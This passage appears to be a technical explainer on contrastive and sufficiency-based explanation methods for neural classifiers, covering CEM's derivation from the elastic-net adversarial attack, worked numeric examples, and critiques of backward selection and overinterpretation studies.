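A second experiment covers seven types of skin lesion. The photographs have no attribute labels, so Luss and colleagues trained another network to find factors of variation and picked ten that correspond to size, roundness, darkness and border sharpness. In one case, the classifier labelled a lesion as melanoma but would have labelled it as a nevus, or mole, if it had been rounder. This fits medical knowledge, since melanomas tend to be asymmetrical.

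Pertinent positives in this method are still parts of the picture. The search divides each image into about 200 small regions and keeps as few as it can. Luss and colleagues compared the results with LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, and Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from the network's gradients.

| Images | Method | Average regions kept | Kept part gets the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
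| Faces | Luss and colleagues | 16.0 | 100% |
| Faces | LIME | 75.1 | 30% |
| Faces | Grad-CAM | 17.6 | 30% |
| Skin lesions | Luss and colleagues | 66.7 | 100% |
| Skin lesions | LIME | 108.3 | 100% |
| Skin lesions | Grad-CAM | 95.6 | 50% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because the search adds regions until the original class returns. LIME and Grad-CAM don't aim to find a part that is sufficient by itself, so the smaller number of regions is more informative than the 100% figures.

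Luss and colleagues also surveyed 200 people who work in information technology. The team's explanations scored slightly higher for usefulness, mainly because of the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. Some of the advantage may come from the format, because the pertinent negatives named the changes in words, while people had to interpret the other explanations from pictures.

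The attribute approach has two weak points. First, the search is only penalized for lowering an attribute, so it can still do so. One "pertinent negative" turned a woman into a man partly by removing her fringe. Second, the explanations depend on accurate attribute functions. The function for "oval face" was correct on only 63.7% of test images, yet two of the five face explanations in the paper's main figure include an oval face.

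### Preferring realistic inputs

A search limited to additions or to deletions can still return scattered specks that no one would recognise as part of a digit. Dhurandhar and colleagues discourage this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digits well and most other images badly, so its error is a rough measure of how unrealistic an image is. The search adds this error to its other penalties, so it can still return an unrealistic image if the other penalties are low enough.

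In the digit experiments, the autoencoder penalty made explanations easier to read but also larger. For one 2, the pertinent positive was a small piece of the tail without the penalty, but a thicker tail and much of the curve with it. The autoencoder was trained on whole digits, so the penalty is probably higher for a fragment, which pushes the search towards keeping a complete digit. The larger explanation tells the reader less about how little of the 2 the classifier needs.

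An autoencoder also needs a lot of data. Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out when explaining a classifier of brain scans, because they had only 293 people, each described by a 200 × 200 table of connections between brain regions. An autoencoder trained on so few people could easily penalise a normal brain that differed from theirs. They also left it out for the invoices, because any combination of features was plausible and there was little for it to rule out.

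### Keeping values exactly or approximately

Artelt and Hammer wanted a method for simpler classifiers and small datasets, where an autoencoder is often unavailable. The 2018 search adds up several penalties, each with a weight that someone has to choose. Artelt and Hammer instead require the class to stay the same and minimise only the L1 size of what remains, so there are no weights to tune. For a linear classifier this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly and exactly.

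The approximate version, one of two, is the two-step method described earlier, which lets kept features change. With logistic regression on the Iris data, its second step cut the average gap between the kept features' values and their original values from 0.62 to 0.01. On a breast cancer dataset, the second step left the gap at 0.89.

The exact version keeps as few features as possible, each at its original value. This is usually hard, but for a linear classifier it only requires sorting the features by their contribution to the score. Suppose the six-feature classifier had a constant of −3.5 instead of −0.5. The present features a, b and c contribute 3, 1 and 1. Taking the largest first, a alone falls short of the 3.5 needed, but a and b together contribute 4. Keeping a and c would work equally well, so there can be more than one smallest set. With logistic regression, the approximate version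 kept as few features as the exact one on all four datasets that Artelt and Hammer tried.

As written, however, the first step of the approximate version has no rule on direction and uses the original input only to look up its class. It therefore solves the same problem for two very different inputs of the same class. If the original six features could take any value, the step could return d at just below −1/6 as readily as a at just above 1/6, although d is absent from the input. Keeping every value between the baseline and its original value would prevent this, and the formulation allows such limits on each feature.

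Artelt and Hammer also use a limit to keep results realistic: they estimate from the training data how common different kinds of input are, and require the result to lie where the data are dense. On handwritten digits, the smallest pertinent positives often had very few pixels or none. With the density limit they looked like digits, but Artelt and Hammer had to stop keeping the values close to the originals.

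## Turning an attack algorithm into an explanation algorithm

The search problems so far involve finding the smallest or largest change to the input that meets a condition on the predicted class. A gradient-based optimiser can't use this condition directly, because the class stays the same under most small changes and then switches abruptly. Attack algorithms replace the condition with a loss that falls gradually as the input approaches another class. The contrastive explanations method (CEM), published by Dhurandhar and colleagues in 2018, takes its loss and most of its steps from Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack (EAD). Pin-Yu Chen is an author of both papers.

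### The attack's loss and penalties

EAD borrows its loss from Carlini and Wagner. For an untargeted attack, it is

h(x) = max(logit of the original class − highest other logit, −κ)

AIX360's *CEM MNIST*, a tutorial for IBM's toolkit, explains a handwritten 3. The classifier gives 3 a logit of 19.4 and the runner-up, 5, a logit of 14.4, so h starts at about 5. It falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. With κ set to 0.9, as in the tutorial, h keeps falling until another digit leads by 0.9, then stays flat. Researchers call h a hinge loss because of this bend. Past the bend, only the penalties on size still influence how the input changes.

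Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits. The attack always reached a randomly chosen class when they applied the hinge to logits, but only in 44% to 74% of cases when they applied it to softmax probabilities, depending on how they kept the pixels within range. Logits change at a fairly steady rate between an image and its adversarial example, but probabilities hardly change near the original image and then change very fast. A related loss on probabilities needed an average weight of about a million to start the search, and that weight was far too large later in the search.

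EAD then solves this problem, with every feature of x0 + δ kept between 0 and 1:

minimise w · h(x0 + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The weight w sets how much changing the class matters compared with keeping δ small. (This weight is c in the papers, but c is already a feature of the six-feature classifier.) The other two terms form the elastic net, a penalty from statistics, and β sets the share of the L1 term. When β is 0, this is the problem that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack solves.

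Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the L1 term with β set to 0.001 and a randomly chosen target class. They selected the final result from all the successful ones in two ways, by smallest elastic-net penalty or by smallest L1 norm.

| Images | Attack | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Carlini and Wagner | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| Digits | EAD, smallest penalty | 17.4 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
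| Digits | EAD, smallest L1 | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| Photographs | Carlini and Wagner | 232.2 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Photographs | EAD, smallest penalty | 69.5 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| Photographs | EAD, smallest L1 | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

All of these attacks succeeded every time. On photographs, EAD cut the total change by up to 82%, but its largest single change was about ten times as big. An attacker has to weigh the smaller total against strong changes to single pixels, which may be easier to see, but the result is mostly a gain for explanations because they should involve few features.

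### How the search takes a step

The L1 penalty needs special treatment because it pulls every non-zero entry of δ towards zero at the same rate, however small the entry is, so ordinary gradient steps tend to jump over zero instead of landing on it. Carlini and Wagner keep pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each one as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and optimising v, which makes this problem worse. When Chen and colleagues added the L1 penalty to this version and raised β from 0 to 0.01, the mean L1 norm on digits fell only from 22.5 to 22.3. With the algorithm they chose instead, it fell from 22.6 to 13.6.

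That algorithm is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. In CEM, each iteration has four parts:

1. Take the gradient of everything except the L1 term, and move against it by the step size α.
2. Shrink the result. Subtract β from every entry above β, add β to every entry below −β, and set the rest to exactly zero.
3. Project, which means moving every entry that is out of its allowed range to the nearest allowed value.
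4. Add momentum by continuing a little further in the direction of the last move, and project again.

Let g be the objective without its L1 term, S the shrinkage and P the projection. Starting from δ₀ = y₀ = 0 and k = 0, the updates are:

- δₖ₊₁ = P( S( yₖ − α∇g(yₖ) ) )
- yₖ₊₁ = P( δₖ₊₁ + k/(k+3) · (δₖ₊₁ − δₖ) )

The CEM paper's definition of g leaves out the weight w. This must be a mistake, since w would then have no effect on the steps. The EAD paper and Seldon's code both include w.

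In the textbook version of the algorithm, the second part shrinks entries by α times β, but EAD and CEM shrink them by β. This makes the L1 penalty 1/α times as strong as in the formula. Dhurandhar and colleagues set β to 0.1 and start α at 0.01, so the L1 term starts with an effective weight of 10 instead of 0.1. An entry at zero can then move only if w times the slope of the loss is greater than 10. The step size α falls during the run while the shrinkage stays the same, so the effective penalty keeps rising.

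After each step, the algorithm checks whether the result meets the condition on the class. It stores the successful result with the smallest elastic-net penalty, so a failed last step doesn't affect the output.

### Finding the weight

If w is too small, the penalties keep the input from changing enough to change its class. If it is too large, the search crosses the boundary with a bigger change than it needs. On digits, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with a weight below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They recommend the smallest weight that works. In their tests, this gave a result within 5% of the best they could find in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

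CEM looks for this weight by trial and error. It starts at 0.1 and runs nine rounds of 1,000 iterations each. Until a round succeeds, each new round uses ten times the previous weight. After a success, the search lowers the weight. In Seldon's code, every round after the first success uses the midpoint between the largest weight that has failed and the smallest that has worked. Each round starts again from the beginning, and the final explanation is the best result from all the rounds.

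### What CEM changes

Compared with an untargeted EAD attack, the two explanation searches differ as follows.

| Part of the algorithm | EAD attack | Pertinent negative | Pertinent positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the classifier | x0 + δ | x0 + δ | δ |
| Start | the original input | the original input | nothing kept |
| Loss stops falling when | another class leads by κ | another class leads by κ | the original class leads by κ |
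| Elastic net penalises | the change | the additions | the part kept |
| Allowed values | anything in the feature's range | additions only | between the baseline and the original value |
| Autoencoder penalty | none | on x0 + δ | on δ |

The search for a pertinent negative keeps the attack's loss and elastic net. The projection now cancels every deletion, and an optional autoencoder penalty adds γ times the squared reconstruction error. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 100 when they use an autoencoder and to 0 when they don't.

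The pertinent positive needs more changes. With the baseline at 0, the problem is

minimise w · h⁺(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂², with each δᵢ between 0 and x0ᵢ

where AE(δ) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of δ and

h⁺(δ) = max(highest other logit − logit of the original class, −κ)

The two logits are swapped, so minimizing the loss adds features to a blank input until the original class has the highest logit. The penalties counteract this by favoring the removal of features.

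Carlini and Wagner warn that projection can work badly with momentum, because it changes the point from which the next step starts. CEM uses both. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, though, projection did about as well as the tanh method when the loss was the hinge on logits. The mean L2 change for a random target class was 3.41 with projection and 3.47 with tanh.

The EAD implementation in Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, closely matches Seldon's CEM code. Both use the same shrinkage, momentum formula, success test for a change of class and rule for adjusting the weight. The main difference from the search for a pertinent negative is that the attack code does not restrict the direction of changes.

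### A pertinent negative, step by step

The six-feature classifier shows how much the projection matters. Its score was

3a + b + c − 3d − e − f − 0.5

and the input has a, b and c at 1 and the rest at 0, for a score of 4.5. Let the score be class A's logit and let class B's logit be 0. Features may now take any value from 0 to 1. The step size stays at 0.1, β is 0.1, κ is 0 and there is no autoencoder.

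With w at 1, the first step goes like this:

| Feature | Gradient step | After shrinkage | Unconstrained attack | Additions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| b and c | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| e and f | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six features have a slope of only 1, so their first move of 0.1 is no bigger than the shrinkage, which cancels it. The unconstrained attack lowers a and raises d, and the score drops to 3.3. In the additions-only search, the projection also cancels the change to a, and the score drops only to 3.9.

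The unconstrained attack continues in the same way and crosses into class B at the fifth step. By then it has lowered a and raised d by about 0.79 each, and the score is −0.26. The additions-only search raises d to 0.36, then 0.52, and reaches the maximum of 1 at the eighth step. The score is then 1.5, e and f still can't overcome the shrinkage, and the remaining iterations change nothing. The search would also fail with the textbook amount of shrinkage. In that case e and f would each rise to about 0.45, but the score would stop at 0.6, still in class A.

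The search over w rescues it. These are the first five rounds, starting from CEM's usual weight of 0.1:

| Round | w | What happens | Size of first success (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | nothing moves | none |
| 2 | 1 | d rises to 1, and the score stops at 1.5 | none |
| 3 | 10 | step 1 gives d = 1, e = f = 0.9 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 5.5 | step 2 gives d = 1, e = f = 0.81 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 3.25 | step 4 gives d = 1, e = f = 0.75 | 2.50 |

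The weight of 10 works immediately but makes a larger change than necessary. Halving the gap twice brings the change down to almost exactly the minimum, where e and f together add slightly more than 1.5 once d is at 1.

So an attack can succeed where an additions-only search fails, even with the same input, classifier and weight. A user who fixed w at a value that suited the attack would wrongly conclude that no pertinent negative exists. The additions-only answer is also larger than the smallest unconstrained change (2.5 compared with 1.5), because the search can't use the feature that does the most to keep the input in class A.

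### A pertinent positive, step by step

The search for the pertinent positive starts from a blank input, which has a score of −0.5 and so belongs to class B. The loss pushes up the features that support class A. With w at 0.1, all features stay at 0. With w at 1, the first gradient step raises a by 0.3 and b and c by 0.1 each. Shrinkage then reduces a to 0.2 and b and c to 0. The projection keeps d, e and f at 0 because they were absent from the original input.

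The score is now 3 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the class is A. After one step, the search has found its first pertinent positive, which consists of feature a at a fifth of its original strength.

The loss is now flat, so only the penalties affect the search. The next step cuts a to 0.06, which is too small to keep the class, and the loss takes effect again. The search then swings across the boundary, and by the sixth step it has found a smaller successful value of a, about 0.175. The next round, with w at 0.55, reduces a to 0.169, close to the limit of 1/6 worked out earlier.

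More iterations and rounds therefore make the feature fainter and never return it to full strength. On a digit, this could produce a dim version of a stroke. In this example, the class also stays the same with a at full strength, but in a neural network, brightening the kept pixels to their original values could in principle change the class again. Running the classifier once more on the brightened image would show whether it does.

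The starting point has another consequence. The search decides which features to bring in from the slopes at the blank input, and these can be misleading. Take a classifier with two features, p and q, both at 1 in the input, and the score

max(0, p + q − 1) − 0.25

The input scores 0.75 (class A) and the blank input scores −0.25 (class B). At the blank input, a small increase in p or q doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a larger weight. All nine rounds would fail, even though keeping both features works. A search that started from the full input and removed features would not have this problem. Real networks have many units, so a completely flat start is probably rare, but features that only matter in combination are still at a disadvantage.

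### What the released code does

Seldon's code, which extends the code that Dhurandhar and colleagues released, confirms that the kept part starts at zero in each round. The kept part is the difference between the input and its altered copy, and the two are equal when a round begins.

To test a pertinent positive, the code runs the classifier on the kept part, subtracts κ from the original class's score and checks that this class still scores highest. To test a pertinent negative, it adds κ to the original class's score and checks that another class scores highest. If no step in any round passes, the code prints a warning and returns no explanation.

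The paper's version of this test works only when κ is 0. It accepts a step when the loss equals 0, but the minimum of the loss as printed is −κ. The code adds κ to the loss, so that 0 means the class leads by the full margin. The log in AIX360's tutorial is consistent with this correction. At the start of the search for a pertinent positive, with nothing kept, the digit 3 has a logit of −0.10 and the best other digit has 1.04. With a weight of 10 and a κ of 0.9, the corrected loss is 10 × (1.04 + 0.10 + 0.9) = 20.4, which matches the logged 20.48 to within the rounding of the logits.

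The same log shows that the search is irregular on a real network. At a weight of 10, the kept part stayed at zero. The search succeeded at 100, kept nothing at 55 and 77.5, and succeeded again at 88.75. The last four rounds used weights that approached 77.5 from above, and all succeeded. Halfway through each successful round, the L1 size of the kept part ranged from 23.6 to 28.4. Unlike in the six-feature example, it didn't fall steadily as the weight decreased.

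In one round of the search for a pertinent negative, another digit led the 3 by 0.84 after the first step, just short of the required 0.9. By step 500, every addition had disappeared. The rising penalty is a likely cause, because a push strong enough to add a pixel early in a run may be too weak to keep it there later.

The tutorial's final pertinent negative turns the 3 into a 5, but the 5 leads by only 0.30, possibly because a setting switches off features of 0.05 or less. Running the classifier again on the finished explanation is worthwhile, because clean-up after the search can undo part of what the search achieved.

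Settings differ between versions, so results from one may not carry over to another:

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi defaults | AIX360 tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Rounds | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Iterations per round | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 for negatives, 0.1 for positives |
| Weight on squared L2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Scores | logits for digits and brain scans | probabilities | logits |

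Alibi's use of probabilities may bring back the weakness that Carlini and Wagner found, especially when the classifier is almost certain of its answer. Using probabilities also changes the meaning of κ, because a lead of 0.9 is small between two logits but very large between two probabilities. Seldon's guide reports that the paper's values worked well in its simple examples and advises users to test them on their own data.

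### The digit and invoice tests

In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on three datasets, using networks that were small even then. The first dataset was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their classifier was trained on 60,000 images and was 99.4% accurate. They compared CEM by eye with LIME and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. CEM's pertinent negatives included a horizontal line that turns a 4 into a 9 and a loop that turns a 1 into a 6. The other two methods have no equivalent, since they only score what is already in the image. The examples show that CEM can produce sensible pictures, but the researchers didn't report how often it does.

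The second dataset was the corporation's invoices, which the network sorted by risk with 91.6% accuracy. In one high-risk case, the pertinent positive was unusually high spending with the vendor, a risky type of goods and an address that was just a PO box. The pertinent negative was two things the vendor lacked, registration with the corporation and a business identification number. An expert agreed that having these would have lowered the risk somewhat.

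Experts judged 45 randomly chosen invoices, 15 from each risk level, and decided whether each explanation was suitable for the classification.

| Method | Explanations of present features accepted | Pertinent negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | not applicable |
| LIME | 86.6% | not applicable |

CEM scored highest, but 45 invoices are far too few to show that it is better. One invoice is 2.2 percentage points, so CEM leads LRP by about one invoice and LIME by less than two. With 45 invoices, a result of 90.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 96%, and the other two methods' results are well within that range.

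A case-by-case comparison wouldn't help here, although the experts judged all three methods on the same invoices and such a comparison can be more sensitive than comparing totals. Suppose CEM and LIME differed on only two invoices and CEM was judged better on both, which is about the most favourable reading of the figures. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be judged better on both invoices half of the time. To reliably detect a gap as small as the one between CEM and LIME, a study with separate invoices for each method would need about 1,200 per method.

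There are other reasons for caution. Three of the four percentages don't match any whole number of invoices out of 45, so they may be averages over several experts. LIME and LRP don't produce pertinent positives, so Dhurandhar and colleagues used the features with positive scores as a stand-in. The experts judged whether an explanation made sense for the invoice, not whether the network relied on the features in the explanation. If the network reached the right risk level for a bad reason, experts would rate a faithful explanation poorly.

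### The brain scan test

The third test used brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. The scans recorded how strongly activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. A single-layer network classified them with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing "autistic". Dhurandhar and colleagues explained the network's output for ten people, five from each predicted class.

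For four of the five people the classifier labelled autistic, the pertinent positives tended to involve the brain's visual network, with a probability above 0.26 among seven networks. For all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, which is most active at rest. The other five people showed the reverse pattern. LRP picked out the visual network in only two of the five autistic cases, and Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that CEM finds such patterns more robustly. They also note that CEM's results agree with earlier research on autism.

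That conclusion is based on a difference of two people. The classifier is also wrong about four times in ten, so some of the people it classified as autistic may well not have been. CEM explains the classifier's output whether or not that output is correct. Agreement with earlier research is mildly encouraging because it suggests the network learned something real, but it can't show that the explanations describe the network accurately.

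### Why every explanation passed

Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran each finished explanation through the classifier. On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. They take this 100% success rate as a reason to trust the method.

As in the later tests by Luss and colleagues, the search almost guarantees this result, because it stores a candidate only if the candidate already passes the same test on the same classifier. Repeating the test afterwards mainly checks for errors introduced in between. A poor search would also score 100% on the explanations it returned, even if they were ten times larger than necessary.

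The result shows that the search found a solution for every input tested. This is easy to achieve for pertinent positives, because the whole input is always an allowed answer and has the right class by definition, so a solution always exists at a margin of 0. The result is more informative for pertinent negatives, because some inputs have no additions that would change their class.

It would be more useful to report how large the explanations are compared with the smallest possible ones, or how often they remain valid under conditions the search didn't optimise for. For example, one could keep the pertinent positive and replace the black background with parts of other digits. The 100% figure would be the same even if every pertinent positive failed that test.

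## Finding sufficient features by removing everything else

The gradient search for a pertinent positive starts from a blank input and adds features until the classifier predicts the original class. A more direct method starts from the full input and removes features one at a time, as long as the prediction stays the same. This method needs no loss function. It either keeps a feature at its original value or removes it, so it can't return a stroke at a sixth of its original brightness.

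### Backward selection, step by step

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, call the sets that their version finds sufficient input subsets. The user picks a score, usually the probability of the predicted class, and a threshold τ that the score must reach. A subset counts as sufficient if the score reaches τ when every other feature is at its baseline, for which they generally use the feature's average over the data. This is the same limited guarantee that a pertinent positive gives. The procedure has four steps:

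1. Take out each remaining feature in turn, run the model and put the feature back. Then permanently remove the feature whose absence leaves the score highest.
2. Repeat until no features are left, and record the order.
3. Starting from the blank input, put features back in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The features now in place form one subset.
4. Remove that subset from the original input. If the remaining features still reach τ together, go back to step 1 with only those features. Otherwise stop.

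In the six-feature classifier, the score is 3a + b + c − 3d − e − f − 0.5, and the input has a, b and c present. Let τ be 0. The procedure removes d, e and f first, since they are already absent and removing them changes nothing, then b, c and finally a. Putting a back raises the score to 2.5, so the first subset is {a}. The features b and c still score 1.5 without a, and two more passes return {c} and {b}. The procedure finds all three pertinent positives, while a single class-keeping search returns one. With τ at 1 the subsets are {a} and {b, c}, and with τ at 2 the only subset is {a}.

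Removal continues after the score drops below τ because the score can recover later. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first drop would have left a larger, less readable set of pixels than the full sweep did.

Dropping any single feature from a subset provably takes the score below τ. The features outside all the subsets provably can't bring the score up to τ, even together. If the blank input already reaches τ, the procedure returns nothing.

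The main drawback is cost. With n features, the first removal takes n runs of the model, the second takes n − 1, and so on, which adds up to about n²/2 runs per subset. A digit of 28 × 28 pixels needs about 308,000 runs, and a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels needs about 4 billion. (A stricter and slower variant checks each removal with a verifier, a program that can prove how a network behaves.)

### When removal misses a smaller set

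The guarantee covers dropping one feature from the subset, but a different subset may be smaller. Suppose an input has four features, p, q, r and s, all present, and the model's confidence is:

- 0.9 if q, r and s are all present;
- otherwise 0.8 if p and q are both present;
- otherwise 0.

With τ at 0.7, the smallest sufficient set is {p, q}. But removing p from the full input leaves the confidence at 0.9, while removing r or s lowers it to 0.8 and removing q lowers it to 0. The procedure therefore removes p first and ends up with {q, r, s}. It never finds {p, q}, because its subsets can't share features and the first one already contains q. Carter and colleagues show that the procedure does find every alternative under certain "either" rules whose alternatives share no features.

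Simple searches can also do poorly in practice. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared four new searches with established methods such as LIME on six text datasets, giving each method the same computing budget. Only a parallel local search consistently beat trying feature sets at random.

### Faster versions for text and photographs

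*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which applies the same idea to sentences. The method estimates each word's importance from one gradient calculation, deletes the least important word and repeats until another deletion would change the model's answer. To find even shorter inputs, Feng and colleagues added a beam search that considers up to five of the least important words at each step.

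For photographs, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, also rank features by gradient, but they remove 100 pixels at a time. This takes about 900 gradient calculations per photograph instead of 4 billion runs, and a batch of 32 photographs takes one to two minutes on ten graphics processors. The remaining pixels still have to reach the threshold, but there is no longer a guarantee that all of them are needed.

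| | Sufficient input subsets | Input reduction | Batched gradient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses what to remove by | testing every remaining feature | gradient | gradient |
| Removes per step | one feature | one word | 100 pixels |
| Must preserve | a score of at least τ | the same answer | a score of at least τ |
| Stops removing | when nothing is left, then rebuilds | before the answer changes | when nothing is left, then rebuilds |

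### Questions that people cannot answer

Feng and colleagues tested input reduction on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

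One SQuAD paragraph says that Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model got right and gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The model's accuracy on both versions is 100% by design.

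| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
| SNLI, "follows" | 1.5 for all of SNLI | 76% | 28% |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | | 76% | 61% |
| SNLI, "neither" | | 55% | 53% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |

Workers also compared the reduced versions with versions of the same length made by deleting words at random. They had little preference between the two.

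Some of these results are less strange than they look, because the model still receives the whole paragraph or picture. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) repeated the SQuAD test with BERT and XLNet, two larger language models pretrained on a lot of general text. The reduced questions still averaged only two or three words, and the most common one, at 40%, was an empty question. In those cases the paragraph alone was enough to produce the answer. Likewise, the word "did" may have contributed very little to an answer that the model would have given by default.

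### Images with 95% of the pixels missing

Carter and colleagues ran the exhaustive search on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, birds and lorries. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels. The researchers kept the 5% that the search removed last, about 51 pixels, and set the rest to the average value.

Three networks classified these fragments almost as accurately as the full images. ResNet18's accuracy, for example, fell only from 95.2% to 94.8%, and on average all three were slightly more confident than on the full images. The small loss of accuracy, like CEM's 100% success rate, is mostly a result of the method, but the networks needed surprisingly few pixels. On fragments made of randomly chosen pixels, the same networks did no better than guessing.

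Four people tried to classify 100 of the fragments and got 19% right, where guessing would give 10%. They got 40% right when shown 30% of the pixels and 68% when shown half. Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. The pixels for "pizza" were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. Across many images, the pixels clustered at the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds.

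That conclusion calls for some caution, because the location of the pixels also depends on the search method. Carter and colleagues' gradient version also found pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10, but its maps differed from those the exhaustive search gave for the same networks. For one network, the exhaustive search favoured the bottom edge only because of how it broke ties.

### The reverse of an adversarial example

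A masked image is the opposite of an adversarial example, because a person no longer recognises anything in it but the classifier's prediction stays the same. Both kinds of input show that the classifier responds to something that people don't perceive or can't use.

An attacker adds a pattern to the image, whereas here each surviving pixel keeps its original colour, so any evidence it provides was already in the photograph. Carter and colleagues found that even a network trained to withstand small adversarial perturbations also classified meaningless fragments with at least 99% confidence.

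Feng and colleagues compare their reduced questions to "rubbish examples", an older term for inputs that a network classifies confidently but a person would not assign to any class. A single deletion can sometimes produce one. In one example, a paragraph states where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction deletes "Broncos" first. A person can no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model gives the same answer with about the same confidence.

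### A flawed model or an unfamiliar input

These results have two possible explanations. The first is that the explanation method is accurate and the model is flawed. If a network can classify an image as pizza from the edge of a plate, a faithful explanation should show the plate, however odd it looks. Carter and colleagues take this view and warn against methods that favour explanations people expect, because such methods could hide the flaw.

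Some evidence suggests that backward selection can find meaningful features when a model has learned them. In their 2019 paper, Carter and colleagues applied it to 422 networks that predict whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. The feature subsets it found matched the known binding patterns more closely than the results of the other methods they tried, including LIME and integrated gradients.

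The second explanation is that masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's outputs on them reveal little about how it handles ordinary inputs. A network trained on whole photographs has never had to classify 51 scattered pixels on a plain background, and it was not trained to give such images low confidence.

Hase and colleagues develop this objection. They accept that masking causes the change in a given model's output, but they argue that training doesn't determine the output for unfamiliar inputs, so it depends heavily on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method replaces each word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The method then compares the model's output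 for each word with its output for the symbol, which is largely arbitrary.

If they are right, sufficient sets should vary between networks that differ only in their random starting point, and on CIFAR-10 they do. One ResNet18 network classified its own 5% fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same data classified them with 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that a network could learn to use many different patterns, but the result fits the objection equally well.

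Language models are more consistent. Longpre and colleagues found that reduced questions from models with different random starts overlapped by 57% (100% means identical), compared with 14% for questions shortened at random. Most of that overlap therefore can't be explained by accidents of training.

### What retraining shows

If the problem is that masked images are unfamiliar to the network, training on them should remove it. Carter and colleagues masked all but a chosen 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 training and test image, then trained new networks on the masked images. These networks did about as well as networks trained on full images, while networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns that also hold for new images.

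However, the choice of pixels could also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can leak information about the class. If a search kept the top left corner of every cat image and the bottom right corner of every dog image, a new network could tell them apart without using any colours. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the search used an existing network to guide the choice of pixels in both the training and test images, and aimed to preserve that network's answer.

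The accuracy figures fit this explanation:

| Pixels chosen with | Accuracy of that network on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The results depend more on which network guided the choice of pixels than on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy when trained on full images but 94.9% when trained on 5% of the pixels, if ResNet18 guided the choice. Hiding most of an image can't add information about what it shows, so the extra accuracy probably comes from ResNet18's predictions. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues chose pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, which prevents the true label from leaking when the guiding network is wrong. However, the predicted label can still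 leak, and it is usually correct.

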